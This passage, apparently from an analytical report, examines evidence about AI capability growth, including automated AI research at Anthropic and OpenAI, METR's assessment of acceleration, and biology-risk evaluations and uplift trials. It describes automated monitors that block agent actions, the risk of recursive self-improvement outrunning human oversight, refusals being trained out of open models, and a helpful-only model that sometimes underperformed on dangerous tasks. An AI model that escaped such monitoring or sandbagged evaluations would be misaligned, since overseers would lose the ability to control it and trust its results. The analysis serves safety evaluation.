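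Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which every stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with further effort, such as reviewing code. If output from the previous stage grows by a factor A while the further effort stays fixed, the next stage grows by:

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ is how heavily the stage depends on the earlier output, and σ is how easily that output can replace the further effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is one half, for illustration, 2.8 times as many commits raises the next stage by 24 per cent. An infinite supply would raise it by only 26 per cent. Once code is plentiful, even a much better coding model hardly changes the amount of finished software.

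The modest rise in releases is therefore weak evidence that benchmark gains are illusory. It is also a poor guide to danger, because an attacker doesn't need colleagues to review the code or customers to download it. Similar bottlenecks could still slow a harmful project that depends on human judgement or lengthy experiments.

Success rates on real tasks are a closer comparison. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal company data to estimate that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. For OpenAI, the estimate from benchmarks is 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because task length depends on who is timed, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. That would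 still leave a factor of about three, which messier work could explain. The exact ratio is uncertain because the benchmark estimate is extrapolated from a general index.

### Whether the gains are only in the tests

Scores have also risen steadily on indexes that combine many benchmarks, which is good evidence that models have gained more than familiarity with a few tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. If the answers to one benchmark leak, its scores move out of line with the rest and the index changes only a little. Despite his criticism, Naam accepts that the index has climbed for years. He also reports that a rise of about five points has coincided with a doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon, so progress on METR's coding tasks has tracked progress on other tests.

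Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A leak from one or two benchmarks couldn't easily produce that acceleration.

Averaging removes errors peculiar to one test, but not errors that all the tests share. Most benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks that software can grade, and such tasks also suit reinforcement learning. If developers train heavily on them, scores may rise on every benchmark in the index while ability at less tidy work lags behind. A broad index is therefore good at exposing test-specific gain on SWE-bench but bad at exposing gain that is specific to benchmarks in general.

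METR has begun to test for this. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Designing evaluations is part of METR's own research, so a long coding horizon can overstate how much of a research job a model could take over.

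## Automated AI research: developers as their own customers

AI developers can learn how much research a model can do by using it in their own work. Anthropic and OpenAI have their models write training code, run experiments and track down faults. A model that does this well is valuable even if the company never sells it, because it speeds up development of the next model the company will sell. Keeping a dangerous model from the public offers some protection against hacking, but it doesn't help much with the risks of automated AI research, because the developer is the user.

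The danger is that AI could speed up its own development so much that people can't adapt their oversight in time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the extreme case, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic worries that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. Even a much smaller speed-up could produce dangerous skills before anyone has tests or safeguards for them.

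Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each model speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose each model makes research 20 per cent faster than the last one did, while the next improvement takes 10 per cent more work. Each step then takes about 92 per cent as long as the one before, and after eight steps models improve twice as fast. If the next improvement takes 30 per cent more work instead, each step takes 8 per cent longer, and progress slows even though each model is a better researcher than the last. People who agree about what today's models can do may therefore disagree about whether progress will accelerate.

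### When the tests ran out

Developers began with tests much like those for coding. In CORE-Bench, for example, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Models also nearly saturated Anthropic's own automated tests of AI research, so the company turned to evidence from its staff and their work.

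That evidence is difficult to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on unpublished material, including internal tests and a staff survey, to assess the risk from automated research. METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, wording and coarse questions, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

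In March, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower but found the claim plausible. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. It also predicts that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought carefully would answer closer to 1.5 than 4.

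The amount of code has risen even more. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, modelled what the increase implies. If every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build, an engineer who used to spend half the day on that work could at most double their output, even if writing code took no time. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that AI is also doing some of the other work, or that engineers now produce code they would once have thought not worth the effort. Anthropic gives examples of the latter, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed clean-up.

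Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement, which it considers people's main remaining advantage. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51 per cent of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent.

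But Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researcher went wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models beat the researcher only about 20 per cent of the time. If every research decision belonged to one of these two groups, researchers would have to go wrong about 68 per cent of the time before a model with these scores beat them on half their decisions.

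Anthropic's most impressive research result came from a project with a clear measure of success. The company gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weaker model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

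*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a less favourable result from an outside test. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they fit Anthropic's own description of models that are much better at carrying out a well-specified experiment than at deciding what is worth doing.

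### A 52-fold speed-up and a pace that hadn't doubled

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much Claude can speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude repeatedly rewrites and times the code, which must still pass a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

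Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the overall speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Anthropic did not claim in either document that AI had caused a sustained doubling, which would cross the threshold in its safety policy.

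Both results can be true because they measure different things. The figure of 52 is how much faster a small program runs after Claude has worked on it, not how much more productive its author becomes. Anthropic warns that the figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that it doesn't represent a speed-up of real training. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from the code that trains Anthropic's largest models.

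Even a real 52-fold speed-up in one part of research would do much less for the whole. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the overall effect:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the accelerated part, and s is how many times faster that part has become. If s is 52, research as a whole becomes 1.11 times as fast when the accelerated part took up a tenth of the original time, 1.42 times when it took up three-tenths, and 1.96 times when it took up half. The work that hasn't been accelerated limits the overall speed-up. Anthropic has already met one such limit, as its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

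The training-code task gave some early warning about one skill. Opus 4 was approaching the researcher's mark in May 2025, about five months before Anthropic's overall progress began to speed up. But the score didn't show when the company as a whole would accelerate, or by how much. Speeding up code is also easy to grade automatically, so some of the rise in the score could be improvement specific to the test.

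### How much of the work Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, a measure of how much AI research is done by AI. The index rates research tasks on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). In *AI is now building AI*, Raj describes the two levels that matter most now. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

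Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. By August, more than 90 per cent of the work had reached AL3 or above, but none had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL5 a system would identify a problem, work out what to do, build and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

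The index measures how Claude and the staff divide the work, and estimating a speedup from it takes further assumptions. Suppose the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of the staff's time and now takes none. If nothing else changed, the same staff could do 1.35 times as much work. Claude's help with the remaining tasks would increase that figure, while time spent supervising Claude or waiting for experiments would reduce it.

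Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is a matter of degree, and most of the work was close enough to it that a slightly more generous rater could raise the total a lot. A rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is probably too large to come from more generous rating alone. To check, Anthropic could have the same model rate the February and August records together, without dates, and ask outsiders to rate a random sample by hand.

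Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to hand over as the first ones. Choosing research directions, where models are weakest, may well take longest to automate.

Anthropic published the index alongside figures on oversight. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it was carried out and blocked about one in 47,000. It made more than a billion decisions that month, so it must have blocked over 21,000 actions. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which escalated about 50 of them to people.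 If the number of agents keeps growing, human reviewers will see an even smaller share of the flagged work unless Anthropic adds more reviewers.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's public reporting is harder to reconcile with its threshold. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three GPT-5.6 models High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, but below High for AI self-improvement. A model is High for self-improvement if it helps as much as assigning a strong mid-career engineer to every OpenAI researcher would.

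On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention.

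At that intervention rate, the system is far from independent, but it can still save a lot of work. If a researcher spends half an hour helping it finish a task that would have taken them six hours, the system has cut the human time by a factor of twelve. Evaluators who want to know whether AI could run a research project alone should count only the tasks that needed no help. To measure how much AI is speeding up a company, they should count all the human hours it saves, including on tasks that needed help.

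An intern who often needs help sounds less capable than a strong mid-career engineer, so OpenAI's announcement doesn't necessarily contradict its July rating. But the High threshold describes an effect on the company, and OpenAI can run many copies of its intern at once. A hundred interns might help a researcher as much as one good engineer, or they might mainly produce work that the researcher has no time to check. We can't tell which from OpenAI's definition of an intern. OpenAI next aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express.

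### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but didn't test the models itself. It also saw records of training, computing and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

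Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's capabilities index supports the estimate of about two, but other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks gave accelerations from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

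When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also warned that the index is skewed toward tasks that are easy to check and that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it was.

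METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up in October 2026, but other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now tried far more.

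In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, but a large personal gain could coexist with a doubling of the company's pace. Under Amdahl's law, making 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast doubles the speed of the whole. The rest could include training runs, which take just as long even if someone sets them up faster. The baselines also differ, because employees compared themselves with having no AI at all, while METR compared Anthropic with a period when its staff already used some.

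METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. If it is right, AI could speed up research faster than new improvements become harder to find, and progress would continue to accelerate. METR wasn't confident in that finding, though, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

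### A threshold that is clear only afterwards

METR's findings don't settle whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it had, based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy. But the threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI, and METR attributed only part of the acceleration to AI. If the pace of research doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, then AI alone made research 1.8 times as fast. For AI alone to double the pace, total progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate. METR's uncertainty easily covers both figures.

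The answer also depends on the baseline period. Anthropic's policy compares progress with the rate from 2018 to 2024, while METR used March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was slower in the earlier period, today's pace is a larger multiple of it. But some of that difference would then come from changes that had little to do with AI doing research, so the answer again depends on how much of the speedup AI caused.

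Most outsiders couldn't have made even this rough calculation. Those who saw only Anthropic's released models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, as thezvi points out. The clearest evidence of lasting acceleration came from internal models, and Anthropic had completed training runs for three of these between July and October. The Claude Haiku 5.5 system card had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

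A threshold based on acceleration that has already happened can't give much lead time. Researchers need results from several models to tell a faster trend from a single jump, and the company is already moving faster while they gather them. METR published its assessment in November 2026, about thirteen months after the trend changed. It estimated that Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress at the old rate in the last year of that period. Each month that reporting is delayed now means outsiders miss about two months of progress at the old rate.

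Earlier signals exist, but nobody has shown how well they predict acceleration. About seven weeks before METR reported a doubling, Anthropic published the sharp rise in the share of work that Claude leads. The rate of human intervention in OpenAI's agent tasks could also be an early signal. A safety policy could tie precautions to such figures. This might trigger precautions over a rise that leads to little extra speed, but some false alarms may be worth accepting in exchange for early warning.

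### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play it down

Internal use brings out a model's abilities more fully than any outside test, because developers have unreleased models, far more computing power, and staff who spend all day finding out what the models can do. Outsiders depend on developers to report the results, and developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate them.

A developer that claims its AI is helping to build the next AI may attract investors, staff and customers for its coding tools. Anthropic was planning a stock-market listing in the same month as METR's assessment, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also calling for the industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid acceleration supports that case. Employees can also exaggerate without meaning to,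 since software developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

On the other hand, admitting that a model has crossed a threshold can oblige the company to take costly precautions, attract regulators' attention and show competitors which methods work. METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. The private version's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

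Anthropic's most dramatic figures, such as eight times as much code and employees who feel 12 times as productive, have no obligations tied to them, while the figure used for its threshold was just below it. Measures of activity normally rise more than measures of progress, so this difference doesn't show that Anthropic skewed the result. But when the estimate is so close to the threshold, small choices of method and wording determine whether the public gets a warning.

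Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. That is a reasonable argument for withholding research methods, but it is less persuasive for withholding overall figures that would show a company's speed but not its methods. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy.

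## Biology and chemistry tests of general models: a risk that rose without being a goal

Until recently, AI companies had little commercial reason to teach general models virology, yet those models now outscore virologists on questions about practical laboratory work. Reflection AI, for example, built Beam, an open-weight model that anyone can download, for coding, reasoning and long tasks with software tools. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a score of 61 per cent for Beam on a test of laboratory methods for human pathogens, the highest of 13 open models. A score of 31 per cent is enough to beat the typical expert.

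### How a general model learns dangerous biology

Most of the knowledge comes from scientific text, which developers want because it makes a model better at science and medicine. The papers that help a vaccine researcher grow a virus could also help someone who intends harm. Reflection collected scientific text and PDF documents for Beam and trained it on science problems, so its skill in biology probably includes some domain gain (D) as well as general gain (G). But Reflection doesn't seem to have aimed at laboratory skill the way OpenAI aimed at security work.

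Better reasoning lets a model apply this knowledge to problems that no paper describes. Finding out why an experiment failed is a lot like debugging a program, because both involve working out which of many possible causes fits the evidence. Much of the evidence in a laboratory is visual, such as the look of cells under a microscope, so image understanding helps too. With software tools, a model can also analyse DNA sequences or control equipment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes three laboratory experiments in which a robot assembled DNA correctly using scripts written by an OpenAI model. Developers improved all these abilities mainly for customers who wanted help with software, charts and documents.

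### Filters, refusals and versions without them

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. The developers of Evo 2, a specialist model that generates DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later trained the model further on data from 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. Filtering may therefore make misuse harder without preventing it.

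Filtering the training data is harder for a general model. Evo 2's developers could remove sequences by species, but a general model learns from papers that are useful to thousands of legitimate scientists and might also help someone make a weapon. Reflection AI removed duplicates, sexual content and personal information from Beam's training text. To limit hacking ability, it also excluded material such as malware source code and collections of exploits. It describes no equivalent filter for biology and says filters for individual harms will come later.

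A developer can also train the model to refuse high-risk requests. Reflection tested this with 398 high-risk biology requests and 144 harmless ones. Beam refused 64.6 per cent of the high-risk requests and responded properly to 97.2 per cent of the harmless ones. Two other open models refused 77.1 and 61.3 per cent of the high-risk requests, and the remaining ten refused 35.9 per cent or fewer. Refusals offer limited protection in an open model, because anyone who has the model can try to train them away.

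A company that runs a model on its own servers can also screen conversations with automated classifiers. Anthropic does this for biology as well as hacking, and grants exemptions to approved users. It also blocks high-priority chemical-weapons content that has no legitimate use.

Refusals can hide a skill, as they do in hacking tests, so Anthropic tests a "helpful-only" version of each model, which lacks the training that makes the model refuse. For Claude Opus 5, it tested several versions and reported the highest score on each test. But Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, still occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks.

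### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the Center for AI Safety introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. Each question presents a practical problem from a virology laboratory, often with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model must select every true statement and no false ones. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material.

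The best model at launch scored 43.8 per cent, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities averaged 22.1 per cent. Scores have since risen. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, gives 57.4 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In July, Anthropic reported 59 per cent for Opus 5, 56 per cent for Mythos 5, 47 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 45 per cent for Sonnet 5. SecureBio's July 2026 release has 279 questions. On a test of that size, each score has a standard error of about 3 points from the choice of questions, which is too large to rank the top three models reliably.

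All-or-nothing marking makes the gap between models and experts look larger than it is. Suppose every question has six statements, and someone judges each one correctly with the same probability *q*:

Chance of a fully correct answer = q⁶

Under these assumptions, the experts would have judged about 78 per cent of statements correctly, the best model of April 2025 87 per cent, and Opus 5 92 per cent. Opus 5's score is more than two and a half times the experts' score, but its accuracy on single statements is less than a fifth higher. Strict marking is reasonable because one wrong detail can ruin an experiment, but the ratio of two VCT scores doesn't measure how much more useful one adviser is than another.

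SecureBio has built several related tests. Reflection ran four of them on text-only questions:

| Test | What it asks | Questions | Score that matches or beats typical experts | Best open model | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | 200 | 33% | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| World-Class Biology | Written answers to research problems | 96 | 14% | 47.9% | 37.9% |
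| VCT, text-only part | Virology methods and troubleshooting | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% | 52% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of concern | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% |

On the pathogen test, all 13 models scored above the expert mark, the weakest at 48.3 per cent. Beating experts was an alarming result in 2025, but it no longer distinguishes current models from one another. Anthropic still counts a VCT score as notable if it reaches the expert average of 22.1 per cent, though the best model of April 2025 had already scored nearly twice that.

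### A thermometer for general ability

If biology skill is mostly a by-product, scores on biology tests should rise and fall with general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this on 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave each model a general capability score by combining its results on twelve ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, using the weights that made the models differ most. They then compared how the models ranked on that score and on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge.

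The correlation was 87.5 per cent for biology, 81.1 per cent for chemistry and 86.0 per cent for cybersecurity. Ren and colleagues print these figures with minus signs because they count a model with more hazardous knowledge as less safe. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5 per cent between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college-entrance tests. Biology scores correlated even more strongly with the amount of computation used in training, at 91.1 per cent.

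In the simple model of a rising score, biology scores seem to include a lot of general progress (G). They probably include little test-specific gain (T), because developers have had no reason to train models for virology tests, although general training on multiple-choice questions could add some. A biology score may therefore be a better measure of a model's general progress than a hacking score from a model trained on exploits.

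In 2024, cybersecurity scores tracked general ability as closely as biology scores did, but that was before OpenAI said it had trained a model directly to find software flaws. Repeating the calculation with 2026 models would help test the distinction between direct and indirect gains. If direct training matters, hacking scores should now track general ability less closely than biology scores do. The repeat would need to include practical hacking tasks as well as multiple-choice questions, because companies train models for the practical tasks.

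Reflection's results suggest that the relationship is weaker among leading models. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came first on the molecular biology and World-Class Biology tests but scored below Beam on the VCT. Beam came eighth on the first two tests, tied for third on the VCT, and came first on the pathogen test. It came eleventh on two tasks in which models used software to design DNA. Ren and colleagues compared models ranging from very small to very large, and a correlation normally weakens when the models are more similar. The standard error on a test of around 100 questions is also about 5 points, so some of these differences in rank are noise.

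Opus 5's VCT score may be another example of the test measuring general ability. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi attributes the model's relative weakness in cyber offence and biological threats partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. If he is right about biology, Opus 5 got the highest VCT score of Anthropic's models in that comparison without such training. Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 stronger in biology overall. It gave both models graded reports from earlier attempts at designing RNA sequences, and Mythos 5 made better use of them on nearly every measure.

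An accurate measurement of G is, by itself, little evidence about harm. The best reported VCT score rose by about 15 points between April 2025 and July 2026. If all of that was G, harmful ability would rise by 7.5 points at the illustrative weight of 0.5, but by only 1.5 points if the need for materials, equipment and hands-on skill reduces the weight to 0.1. Much of the uncertainty about hacking is over the size of T, while for biology it is mostly over this weight, which more multiple-choice questions can't settle.

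### Novices at a computer

To estimate how much a model helps, researchers give people access to one and see what they can do with it. Early studies found that models helped little. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over internet access, too small to be statistically significant. The RAND Corporation, a research organization, found no significant difference in viability between attack plans that teams wrote with a model and those they wrote without one.

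*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with the models of mid-2025. Novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, including the VCT, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between using models and using only the internet. A separate group of 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, each under only one of these conditions.

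Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) and beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use models, so this doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot knows more than a virologist. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting risky information despite the models' safeguards.

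Models working alone often did better than novices who had access to them. Some participants must have overruled correct answers or asked poor questions, and people who learn to use models better may get more help from them.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the same question through hands-on laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 access to leading models and the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without technical guidance in a fully equipped laboratory. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing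 the virus. The researchers had turned off the models' safety classifiers, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know who had used a model.

Four people with models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group, which had no models (6.6 per cent). The difference was far from statistically significant. Because so few people finished, the result is only weak evidence that models don't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with models and 18.8 per cent without. With five completions in the internet group, about 13 people with models would have had to finish for the study's main test to detect a benefit at the usual 5 per cent level, so the trial could have missed a doubling of the success rate.

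Other measures pointed to some benefit. On the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people with models than without. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that a person with AI would be about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as someone without it. The 95 per cent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit a slight hindrance as well as a large benefit. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, which is another reason for caution.

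Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their high scores on the VCT and similar tests. The two trials used models of roughly the same generation, so better AI can't explain why one found a fourfold effect and the other perhaps a 1.4-fold effect.

At a computer, a novice can hand in the model's answer without understanding it. Suppose novices alone get 10 per cent of questions right, the model gets 50 per cent right, and the novices copy its answer four-fifths of the time. They will get 42 per cent right, 4.2 times as many as they would alone. In the laboratory, novices had to turn advice into sterile technique, judge whether cells looked healthy, and notice when the advice was wrong. On the DNA-assembly task, models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials. Novices with access to models placed their first orders sooner, but were no more likely to order the right things.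 Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

Neither trial measured the whole path to a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and let people practise the steps separately, which made the work easier than a real attacker would find it. But four in ten people with access to models never uploaded an image, so a more skilled user might have received much more help. Chan and colleagues also cite a later argument that the need for hands-on knowledge is overstated as a barrier, because current models can accurately guide a user through a difficult procedure for recovering a virus. Success requires accurate guidance, but some participants still struggled in the laboratory, so guidance may not be enough.

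Newer trials have measured only written plans. In Anthropic's virology trial of Mythos Preview, people using the model with software tools scored an average of 0.68, compared with 0.27 for people without the model. Plans written with the model still averaged 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with Opus 4.6, according to *RSP Evaluations*.

Reflection gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3. Eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85 per cent of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices. The zeros support this for most people with so little training and time, but the trial had no group without AI, so it couldn't measure uplift directly. Both models answer at least half the questions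 on the text-only VCT correctly, but that knowledge helped most participants surprisingly little.

### A skill without legitimate customers

Outsiders can judge a hacking model by the flaws it finds in real software, such as those GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox. Legitimate customers don't build biological weapons, so their work can't provide similar evidence of whether a model could help someone do so. Evaluators must instead rely on exercises that resemble parts of the process, which may understate the model's ability.

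Anthropic's tests show signs of this. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by outside reviewers, examined a task in which models and human specialists analyse and design RNA sequences. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. The model had a budget of a million tokens, which would cost about $50 at the public version's price, while the specialists, whose time is expensive, had two to three hours. The reviewers suspected that the model would score higher with a larger budget and asked Anthropic to publish results at several budgets. A company selling the model for this work would have had an obvious reason to try larger budgets already.

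Developers can reply that they pay for this kind of testing even though it brings in no sales. Anthropic worked with SecureBio and two other firms on virology tasks, and the RNA task compares its models with 57 people from the top of the American job market in biology and machine learning. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues and had one representative on the trial's advisory board, although funders had no authority over the design. These efforts are substantial but uneven. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, whose trial had groups of eight to ten people, although OpenAI's GPT-4 study had come earlier.

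Anthropic has also found a partial substitute for legitimate customers. To test Mythos 5.1, it asked five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The task needs some of the same skills as designing a weapon, but a good answer is useful and safe to grade. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably identify them, and seven of the nine participants who gave a view said they couldn't have done the task without the model. This is only suggestive evidence that a model can replace some specialist knowledge, because there were just five teams and no field experiment.

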